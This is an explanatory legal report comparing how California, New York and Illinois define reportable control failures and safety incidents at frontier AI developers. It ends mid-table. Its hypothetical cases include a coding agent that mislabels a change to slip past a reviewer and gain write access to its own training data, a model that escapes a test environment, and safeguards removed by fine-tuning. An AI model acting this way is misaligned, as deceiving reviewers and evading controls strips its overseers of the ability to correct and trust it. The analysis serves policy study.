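# Control failures at frontier AI developers as a reporting trigger: what the law counts, and how the controls would be audited

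## What a control is and what makes its failure reportable

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models could help a person build a weapon or break into computer systems, and some might do damage on their own. The developers therefore use safeguards such as isolated networks, limits on who may copy a model, and staff who check the model's work. Auditors and security engineers call these safeguards controls.

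Several legislatures now require developers to report certain accidents with frontier AI models to the state, but they differ on how serious an accident must be. One proposed wording, "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", would make the failure of a safeguard itself reportable. It first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted use narrower terms.

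### Developers, weights and internal use

California's current law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past this threshold. It is less clear whether the partly trained model is already a frontier model, because that definition uses the past tense ("was trained").

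The Act also defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so, up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a further requirement that the computing for the training run cost more than $100 million. The final version uses California's definition of the model instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. California's technology department must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's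 thresholds.

The developer's most valuable possession is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model, and nobody can take the copy back.

Developers also run their models themselves, including unreleased ones. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a typical case in which a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) has write access to the developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the systems that train and test it. SB 53 refers to "internal use" several times but never defines it. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests that the term may mean updates or modifications to a model. That reading is probably too narrow. The Act requires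 large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which makes little sense unless internal use includes running the model.

### Technical and administrative controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American catalogue of security controls, which it defines as the safeguards or countermeasures an organisation uses to protect a system and its information and to manage security risk.

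A technical control is one that hardware or software carries out. At a frontier developer, for example, network segmentation keeps a test machine from reaching the internet, and a cap on outgoing bandwidth makes a very large file of model weights slow to smuggle out. Another example is a classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

An administrative control is a rule or procedure that people carry out. Examples are the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, manual review of agent-written code before it enters the company's software, and the procedure that ends a contractor's access on the last day of the contract. Carlucci and colleagues compiled a similar set of measures from public documents but warn against assuming that every developer has all of them.

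The two terms are about fifty years old and were originally part of a set of three. The Privacy Act of 1974, as quoted in the data-processing magazine EDP Analyzer (1976), required US federal agencies to establish "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" for personal records. The federal rules on electronic health records adopted all three categories. In eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), the administrative safeguards include risk analysis, sanctions against staff who break the rules and regular review of logs. The technical safeguards include encryption, automatic log-off and a unique identity for each user, and the physical ones are locks, visitor control and similar measures. Other federal standards divide controls differently. NIST's glossary entry *security controls* keeps an older division into "management, operational,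 and technical controls".

SB 1047's phrase names technical and administrative controls but has no physical category. A guarded door could arguably count, since the lock is technical and the guard's instructions are administrative, but adding the word "physical" would have avoided the argument.

The boundary between the remaining two, technical and administrative controls, is also blurry. The health rules count the policies for using a technology among the technical safeguards. Code review at an AI company can also combine the two, as when software blocks every change until a human reviewer clicks "approve". If the reviewer clicks without reading, the control has failed even though the software worked as designed. The label matters little as long as a law covers both kinds, but including the word "administrative" prevents a developer from arguing that a lapse by its staff was not a failure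 of its safeguards.

Industry uses the same vocabulary. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes protective measures as either technical or administrative. It excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture from its scope, although many administrative measures would fall within those areas.

### Four ways a control fails

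Financial auditors have the most developed account of what it means for a control to fail. PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets for auditors who examine the internal controls of US listed companies. It recognises deficiencies in design, where a necessary control is missing or would not meet its objective even if it worked as intended. It also recognises deficiencies in operation, where a sound control does not run as designed or the person running it lacks the authority or competence. And it concedes that people can get around good controls by colluding, or by managers overriding them. That makes four ways to fail, and each has a counterpart at an AI developer:

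- The control is absent. Nobody ever made a rule about which test machines may go online.
- The design is bad. A monitor raises the alarm half an hour after an agent acts, and the agent needs five minutes to do the damage.
- Nobody operates it as designed. The rule demands two approvals, and one employee has lent her security key to the other.
- Someone or something defeats it. A thief uses a stolen password, or the model itself finds a way round the restriction.

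A control can fail because the model defeats it. Bookkeeping has no analogue, because accounts do not act to evade an audit. California's Act makes a version of this failure reportable, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

These differences matter when reading a statute. In ordinary English, a lock that nobody fitted has not failed, but an auditor would still record the missing lock as a deficiency. A law that uses the phrase "failure of controls" without defining it therefore leaves open whether the most careless developer, the one with no control at all, has anything to report. Defeat raises the opposite problem, because controls give only reasonable assurance and a sufficiently good attacker can beat one that was well designed and properly run. This is a control failure in the sense that matters for safety, since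 the safeguard did not hold, even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

A year without incidents is weak evidence that controls work. The PCAOB forbids auditors to infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors in the accounts; they must test the control directly. NIST likewise judges a control's effectiveness by whether it is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome.

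One objection to the whole scheme, made by Carlucci and colleagues, is that safeguards can decay without any single control failing. Suppose that agents write more code each month and the number of reviewers stays the same. Each review gets a little shorter, every approval follows the rules, and after a year the review catches very little. An auditor could record this as bad design, but a duty to report events will mostly miss it because it didn't happen on any particular day. The paper's evidence is limited, since it models a generic developer from public materials and includes no observations of an actual company, but the mechanism is familiar from aviation and chemical plants.

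### Failure, near miss, incident and harm

A control failure means that a safeguard did not work, whether or not people or property were harmed. A near miss is a control failure that causes no serious harm because of luck, a second safeguard or someone's quick reaction.

Each set of rules defines "incident" differently. Under the health-data standards, a security incident includes attempted as well as successful unauthorised access, so a clerk who guesses wrongly at a colleague's password has caused an incident even though every control held. California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower. Several of its forms require a death or injury, so a control failure that harms no one may not count.

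Other industries must report near misses, including in California. The state's *Amusement Rides Safety Law* (Justia, 2022) requires ride operators to telephone the authorities about any death and any injury that needs more than first aid. They must also call about a "major mechanical failure", such as a ride stopping because part of its structure has given way, even if nobody is hurt. *CA Health & Safety Code Section 25510* (Public.Law) requires businesses that handle hazardous materials to report a "release or threatened release" immediately. These reports go to several recipients, including the Office of Emergency Services, which now also receives the reports on AI.

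### The elements of a reporting trigger

A reporting trigger is the set of conditions under which a developer must report. It has six elements, and the laws of California and New York show how each can vary.

The event comes first: what has to happen. It may be an outcome (a theft, an injury) or the failure of a safeguard.

Most triggers then add a condition about consequences. A harm condition makes an event reportable only if it has caused death, injury or damage. In AGORA's text of the California Act, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A risk condition is looser, since the event need only show an increased risk of a very large harm. The Act applies a risk condition to deception by a model, which is reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

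The reporting deadline also depends on what the developer knows. California's reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, a term missing from the Act's list of definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition covers a developer that has the facts but delays drawing the conclusion. Who draws that conclusion may also matter. Carlucci and colleagues found that none of the published frameworks they examined names anyone responsible for incident reporting, though they accept that developers may have such a person in practice.

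The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten it to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal, which members of the public can also use. The 24-hour warnings go to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police. Who receives the reports affects how broadly a reportable event can sensibly be defined. The health-data standards can count failed log-ins because they require a hospital to document them and a contractor to report them to the hospital, but do not send every one to a government office.

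The last element is what the report must contain. California requires four items, and New York requires the same four, as listed by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Neither state has a separate item for identifying which control failed or how.

### An open connection

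Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer sets up an environment to test how well an unreleased model can hack. Company rules require her to cut the environment off from the internet. She opens a connection to install some software, forgets to close it, and leaves the tests running over the weekend. On Monday a colleague notices and closes it. The logs show that the model never used the connection.

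This is a control failure (a sound rule that nobody followed) and a near miss. It is not reportable under California's Act because no qualifying event occurred: nobody gained access to the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and the model did not deceive anyone.

If the law instead covered any failure of a technical or administrative control, with no further condition, the developer would have to report the engineer's weekend lapse and every similar slip in every other team. A harm condition would exclude the lapse. Under a risk condition, whether it was reportable would be open to dispute. The state could argue that a model with hacking skills had a way out for two days and that only its own behaviour kept it in. The developer could answer that the model made no attempt to get out and that one forgotten connection barely changes the odds of a catastrophe. Both positions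 are reasonable, and the wording of the condition ("materially", "demonstrably", "critical") would decide between them.

Even if the law has a risk condition and the weekend meets it, the developer may still have no duty to report if it doesn't know about the failure. If the colleague closes the connection and tells nobody, the company can say that it never discovered anything. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps only if somebody has the facts. An awkward feature of any such law is that the developer with the weakest monitoring has the least to report, since a company that keeps no logs will discover less than one that keeps good ones.

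The deadline can affect whether a developer reports an incident at all. A developer with 72 hours may have to file before anyone has read the logs, and correct the report afterwards. If it has 15 days, it can finish reading them, find that the model stayed where it was, and conclude that there was no incident.

Who receives a report and what it must contain determine how useful it is, not whether the developer owes it. The developer could answer California's four items with the date, a reason, one sentence about an open connection and a "yes" for internal use. An official reading that report could not tell whether the company had no rule about connections, had a bad one, or had a good one that an engineer forgot.

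## California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both required developers to report a failed safeguard even if nobody had been hurt. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a list of reportable events nearly identical to SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on a rewrite that would remove the list.

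### The risk condition in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the formal title of SB 1047, calls the reportable event an "artificial intelligence safety incident". An event qualifies if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring by means of" one of four things:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
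- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which the bill extends to "controls limiting the ability to modify a covered model or covered model derivative";
- unauthorised use of a model that causes a critical harm or materially enables one.

Under the main definition, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A derivative was roughly a modified or unmodified copy of such a model.

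The opening words set a risk condition for all four items. "Demonstrably" means somebody must be able to show the increase in risk, for instance from logs or test results. But the bill sets no minimum size for the increase. If a failure doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million, and the developer can show it, the condition is met. Where California's present law uses a risk condition, it requires a "materially" increased risk.

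The wording is also ambiguous. On the natural reading, "by means of" describes how the incident raises the risk, for example through a failed control. But the phrase could attach to "harm occurring" instead. An incident would then count if it raised the chance of harm through some future control failure, even if every control had held so far. For example, publication of a new way to break into the developer's cloud software might qualify. A court would probably reject this reading, because the duty to report covers only incidents "affecting" the model, but better drafting would have excluded it.

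Three of the four items describe something that a model did or that somebody did with it. Most of these events also involve a control failure, since a thief who copies the weights, for example, has got past a security control. The control clause therefore matters most when a safeguard has failed and nothing else has happened yet. In the example of the test environment that an engineer left connected to the internet for a weekend, the model stayed where it was and nobody misused it. Only the control clause could make that lapse reportable, and whether it did would depend largely on how the word "critical" is interpreted.

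### What makes a failure critical

The bill defines fifteen terms, and neither "control" nor "critical failure" is among them.

"Critical" probably describes either the extent of the failure (the control stopped working altogether) or the importance of the control (it had no backup). It could also mean that the failure threatens a critical harm, but the risk condition already requires that of every incident, and courts usually avoid readings that make a word redundant.

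A developer would have had three days to decide whether "critical" referred to the importance of the control or the extent of its failure, and the two readings can give different answers. Suppose a log-in system breaks and lets everyone on the company network through, but a second log-in still protects the model weights. The first control failed completely, with little effect. Now suppose a filter against biological-weapons questions misses one cleverly worded request out of a million, and the model answers it in full. The filter barely failed, but the state would want to know about it. Judging by the importance of the control fits the bill's purpose better, while judging by the extent of the failure fits its grammar better, since "critical" modifies "failure" and not "controls".

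The missing word "physical" is a smaller problem, because the item on weights covers theft and unauthorised access, including by a burglar. A developer's lawyer would still call the omission deliberate, since the bill elsewhere requires developers to have "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections".

The word "failure" leaves unclear whether a control that never existed can fail, but the same requirement partly resolves this. A developer without reasonable protections would have broken the law directly, whether or not it had an incident to report.

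### Why the bill singles out limits on modification

The bill gives no reason for naming "controls limiting the ability to modify" a model, but its other provisions suggest one by treating modification after training as a main route to disaster. The definition of "post-training modification" covers fine-tuning (further training on additional data), giving the model tools, and removing its safeguards against misuse. The developer had to guard against unsafe modifications and explain how its tests accounted for them.

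This concern has a good technical basis because some safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, exist only in the model's weights. Anyone who can alter the weights can remove these safeguards, so limits on modification protect all of them. Without the explicit mention of these limits, a developer could also have argued that its restrictions on fine-tuning were only commercial terms of service.

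### Critical harm and the duty to report

The risk in question was the risk of a "critical harm". SB 1047 listed:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
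- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute.

The bill gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General, starting when it learned of the incident or of facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. New York's present law repeats this test. Because the definition of an incident included the risk condition, the developer needed facts about the danger as well as the failure. A company that had never examined whether its model could help with weapons might know that a filter was down and still lack grounds to believe that the risk had increased. The bill closed most of this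 gap by requiring developers to assess a model's dangers before release or ordinary use, but a developer could still be unaware of those dangers during training and testing.

The California Legislature did not specify what an incident report had to contain. It expressly exempted safety protocols and audit reports from the state's public-records law, but not incident reports. A developer deciding whether to report a doubtful case would have had to consider that the report would go to the official who could sue the developer, and might become public.

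### What New York changed

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it. The act requires reporting of a "safety incident" and lists four kinds, which clearly resemble those in SB 1047. One is the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", including limits on the ability to modify a model, as in the California bill.

The largest change is in the risk condition. New York's bill requires that an incident occur in a way that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whereas SB 1047 required that the incident itself increase the risk. For example, a model might escape its test environment through a year-old flaw, and engineers might catch it within a minute and repair the flaw. The escape arguably would not have made the world more dangerous than it was the day before, but it would be very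 good evidence that the danger had been greater than anyone thought. New York's wording covers this case more easily, so it is better for near misses.

New York's first RAISE Act is unclear in its own way, because it gives no baseline for "increased" risk. The developer could compare the risk with what it was before the incident, or with what its safety protocol had assumed. In the example of the old flaw, only the second comparison shows an increase. The Act's wording does make clear, as California's did not, that the control must actually have failed.

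The added word "any" affects the meaning of "critical". If the failure of any control can qualify, even an unimportant one, then "critical" more naturally describes how badly the control failed.

New York also counted "a known incidence of critical harm" as a safety incident, so an actual catastrophe was reportable without further analysis. The State Senate's earlier print of the bill lacked this item. Between that print and the final one, legislators left the control clause unchanged but narrowed the definition of critical harm in several ways. For example, the earlier definition covered harm by a model acting with "limited" human intervention, while the final one required "no meaningful" human intervention.

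| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer of a covered model | Developer that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models |
| Unauthorised use of a model | Only if it causes or materially enables critical harm | Any, subject to the risk condition |
| Scale of critical harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage; also comparable grave harms | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
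| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| Contents of the report | Unspecified | Date, reasons why the incident qualifies, short description |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or threaten public safety | $10 million, then $30 million, whether or not harm follows |

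The bills differ in which harms count as critical, as well as in how large the harm must be. New York recognised only two routes to critical harm: weapons of mass destruction, and a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It did not list cyberattacks separately. If a person shut down a power grid by following a model's precise instructions, the attack would have been a critical harm under SB 1047 but would probably fall outside the RAISE Act's definition, because a human carried it out. This also narrows the control clause, since a failed control matters only if it bears on a harm that the statute recognises.

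### Three failures under both texts

A developer runs a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An engineer switches it off for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on, and the public uses the model without the classifier for nine hours.

Nobody operated this technical control as designed, and it failed completely. Whether the failure increased the risk of critical harm depends on the model. If the developer's own assessment found that the model could give real help with a weapon, beyond what an ordinary person could find elsewhere, SB 1047 would most likely have required a report. The developer's best defence would be that the model also refuses such requests, so the failure was not critical.

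Suppose the logs contain no questions about weapons from those nine hours. California could still have said that the risk was higher while the filter was off. In New York, the developer would argue that an outage with no dangerous requests isn't evidence of anything. The state would reply that the outage is evidence that one person can switch off a vital filter without setting off an alarm. The state has the better argument, but its evidence may not count as "demonstrable".

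If the filter blocks hacking requests instead, an outage makes it easier for people to attack infrastructure with the model's help. SB 1047 covers such attacks, but the RAISE Act mostly does not.

Neither text clearly required a report if the managers turned the filter off to save money, because in ordinary English a safeguard has not failed when its owner withdraws it. Both texts separately required appropriate safeguards, so the managers might have broken the law without having an incident to report.

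The developer's safety protocol requires a senior employee to approve each release. The product team is behind schedule and releases the model without asking her.

Nobody operated this administrative control, and the word "any" in New York's bill makes clear that an approval counts as a control. But whether the lapse meets the risk condition depends on what difference the approval would have made. If the tests were complete and reassuring, and the approver would have signed, the lapse made nobody less safe. If the tests were unfinished, or had found a dangerous capability, the release gave the public access to that capability and a report would be due.

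The developer therefore cannot decide whether the skipped review is reportable until it has carried out the review. It is also likely to judge the lapse harmless, since the people judging it have just released the model. New York's wording gives the state a slightly stronger case, because a release process that people can ignore is some evidence of future danger. It would still be hard to call one missed signature demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of a hundred deaths.

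SB 1047 also required the developer to implement its protocol as written, so the skipped approval would have been a violation even if it was not an incident. In that case, though, the developer would not have had to report it to the state within three days.

A developer lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data and screens the data for harmful material. A customer disguises harmful data to get it past the screen and, for a few hundred dollars, removes the safeguards from a copy of the model. The copy answers questions about nerve agents and stays on the developer's servers.

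The clause on modification seems to fit this case closely, because the screen limits the customer's ability to modify the model and he defeated it. A test of the altered copy would supply the demonstrable evidence that the RAISE Act required. The episode would probably also count as "unauthorized use of a frontier model" under the Act, whether or not the screen's failure was critical.

SB 1047 counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This excludes a copy that cost a few hundred dollars to fine-tune, which may well be a drafting mistake. The state would have to argue that the cheap copy is still a covered model because its training history includes the original, expensive run. The control clause helps the state, because the screen limited modification of the original, which certainly was a covered model. But the critical harm must also come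 from a covered model or a derivative, so the state would still need to show that the copy is a covered model.

The result changes again if the developer publishes the weights. When a stranger downloads the model and removes its refusals, no limit on modification has failed, because none existed. SB 1047 also confined the duty to the developer's covered model and to derivatives "controlled by the developer", which suggests that developers had no duty to report what strangers did to their copies. The RAISE Act had no such qualification. Its phrase "any technical … controls" could include the refusals in the weights, in which case a developer of open models might have to report to New York whenever somebody demonstrated a dangerous altered version.

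### Objections to the reporting clause

Most opposition to SB 1047 concerned other matters, chiefly developer liability and the effect on open-source models, but some addressed incident reporting. A coalition letter led by CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, called the reporting requirements unreasonable and vague, and argued that they would deter open-source development. CalChamber (2024) repeated the charge in its April news report. Both documents addressed earlier versions of the bill. The charge of vagueness still holds against the final text, which relies heavily on the word "critical" without defining it. The concern about open source is weaker, given the final text's limit on derivatives.

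Over-reporting is harder to assess. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained that developers of base models would have to report any safety incident affecting those models, while "derivative models", which it said large companies favour, would escape the same standards. This complaint is about who had to report, and it makes the duty sound wider than it was in the final bill, where the definition of "incident" already included the risk condition. Still, a cautious developer facing an undefined term and a three-day deadline might well have reported cases outside that definition.

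Anthropic (2024), in its letter on the amended bill, criticized the deadline, listing "overly short notice periods for incident reporting" among the problems that the amendments had not fixed. But it expected the burdens of these provisions to be manageable if the state implemented them judiciously. The letter is useful evidence because Anthropic would have had to do the reporting, and it objected to the timing of reports, not to the principle.

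A developer might also fear that a report would expose it to penalties. The final text of SB 1047 restricts civil penalties to violations that cause harm or theft or pose an imminent risk or threat to public safety, but it allows injunctions without that restriction. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* therefore overstates the effect of an amendment when it replies to critics that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. A developer that failed to report a harmless control failure would more likely have faced an injunction than a civil penalty.

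New York's Act gave developers more reason to worry than SB 1047 because it dropped the requirement of harm, so a late report alone could bring a penalty of up to $10 million. New York's maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million match SB 1047's limits of 10% and 30% of computing cost for a model at that bill's $100 million floor.

### The veto and the objections to the whole bill

Two broader criticisms of SB 1047 were not about control failures. A coalition letter published in May by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, also called the bill's standards "overbroad, vague, and impractical", but in a passage about an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed to delete that exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would discourage small firms from using open-source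 models.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI is heading. He did not mention incident reporting, but he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", which is also a good argument for reporting near misses.

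The law California passed a year later kept the computing threshold that Governor Newsom had criticised in his veto message, but left out the control clause, which the message had not criticised.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded to the veto the same day in equally general terms. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said the governor could have raised his concerns while there was still time for amendments. He argued that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left developers without binding restrictions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. Both were defending the whole bill, and neither explained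 what a critical failure was or why it should be reportable.

### How New York replaced its definition

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature promptly amend it. New York governors often do this, and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the practice as an alternative to the veto. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

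That criticism fits the control clause well, but it was aimed at the whole bill, and the clause seems to have disappeared because the negotiations started from a different text. According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul opened them with a near copy of California's SB 53, and the legislators won only a handful of changes to strengthen it. They kept the 72-hour deadline, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports, but the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presented the rewritten law as stronger than California's, citing among other things a new state office that would enforce it.

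The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first article and replaces it with one built around the narrower "critical safety incident". It also postpones the Act to 1 January 2027. The repeal takes effect on the same day as the original Act, so the new definition was evidently meant to replace the old one before any developer had to use it.

The first Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records it as entering into force that day with a grace period. Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March. Based on the dates alone, New York's first definition was law for eight days, and a large developer whose controls failed critically on 20 March would have had until 23 March to tell the Attorney General.

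## California, New York and Illinois now: the "critical safety incident"

New York took its new definition from California's SB 53. Illinois adopted it too, in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. In AGORA's copy of California's Act, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
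- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three items require harm. When a safeguard fails without causing harm, only the fourth can apply, and it has a risk condition. The list has no equivalent of SB 1047's phrase about the critical failure of controls. The closest is the fourth item's mention of "controls", which matters only when a model uses deceit against them. (In the third item, "loss of control" means loss of power over the model.) A missing rule, a badly designed monitor, an approval that nobody gave and a safeguard that a person defeats all fall outside the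 definition unless harm follows.

The harm conditions are poorly matched. "Bodily injury" has no minimum, so a developer must report a loss of control that breaks one worker's wrist. But if a developer loses control of a model that then destroys $900 million worth of other companies' data without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer. The third item doesn't apply because nobody was injured, and the second doesn't apply because the damage is below the $1 billion that the Act requires for a catastrophe.

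Under the Act, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in injury, and the developer may never learn of the connection. If a thief copies a model in January, somebody uses the copy to injure people in August, and the developer learns of the connection in December, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in August, but the developer can recognise it as one only in December. National Law Review's summary of the Act could be misread as saying that theft alone is enough, because it mentions access to the weights "or a loss of developer control resulting in death or bodily injury".

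### Catastrophic risk

The second and fourth items both depend on the term "catastrophic risk". California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

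- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same figures, according to the statutory wording in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

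California excludes risk from information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful federal activity, and risk from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Neither SB 1047 nor New York's first RAISE Act listed evasion of control as a separate route to disaster. Adding it helps the state, because a model that evades control has already done one of the three things on the list. The state would still have to connect that evasion to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

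It is unclear whether the second item covers a disaster that falls short of catastrophe. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands but kills three, the catastrophic risk has probably not "materialized", because that risk is one of more than 50 casualties. The text would therefore support a developer that did not want to report the incident.

### What the state would have to prove about a deceptive model

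The fourth item has six elements, and each needs its own evidence.

The model must be a frontier model, and the developer's records of training computation should show whether it is. A smaller model that the developer uses to monitor a larger one may fall below the threshold, in which case the developer would have no duty to report it if the smaller model deceived them.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the Act does not define. An investigator would compare what the model told its supervisors with what it did, using logs of its actions, its messages and any written reasoning the developer keeps. This makes false statements fairly easy to find. Omissions are harder to judge, for instance when an agent lists nine of the ten files it changed. Errors are also harder to judge, because a model that misreads a test result and reports success leaves much the same trace as one that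 lies about it. Repetition would help to distinguish lies from errors, especially if the false statements appear only where a true one would have set off an alarm.

The deceit must be "against the frontier developer". Deceiving a customer, or breaking into another company's network under a false identity, isn't enough by itself.

The model must deceive the developer "to subvert" its controls or monitoring. That phrase describes an aim, so an attempt that the developer catches can qualify. No other part of the definition makes a near miss reportable. The evidence has to identify a particular safeguard and show how the deception related to it. Nothing limits "controls" to technical ones, so misleading a human reviewer should count.

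The event must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers regularly test models for deception, and this exclusion means they don't have to report every such test. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its safeguards. A test of hacking skill has a different purpose, so deception during one should still be reportable. The best evidence of a test's purpose is a plan the developer wrote before running it. The exclusion matters for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the OpenAI model involved had escaped from a test, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

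Last, the model must act in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Showing this requires an assessment of what the model could do if it escaped control, and a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The Act doesn't supply a baseline, and neither did New York's first version.

Suppose a coding agent needs a reviewer's approval for any change to the system that stores its training data. It labels one change as a correction to a comment, and the reviewer approves it unread. The change lets the agent edit the data. The first five elements are probably present, because a frontier model has deceived an employee during ordinary work to get past a control. The dispute would be about the sixth, a *material* increase in risk. The developer could say that the agent was trying to finish a task faster and was not close to hurting anyone. The state could answer that a model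 with power over its own training can shape what its successors do. The state's argument is more worrying, but a single mislabelled change is weak evidence that the increase was material.

Now suppose the agent finds a type of file that the review software skips, and puts the change there under an accurate label. The control has failed, and the agent has the same power over its training data. But the agent hid nothing, so the developer has a good argument that it owes no report.

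### How SB 53 lost its wider definition

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that published its final report in June 2025. Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then wrote two analyses of the bill, both titled *SB 53* (2025). The first covers the 8 July version and the amendments that the committee proposed for its hearing on 16 July. The second covers the 5 September version, for a hearing on 11 September.

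| | Bill of 8 July | Committee's amendments, 16 July | Bill of 5 September, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
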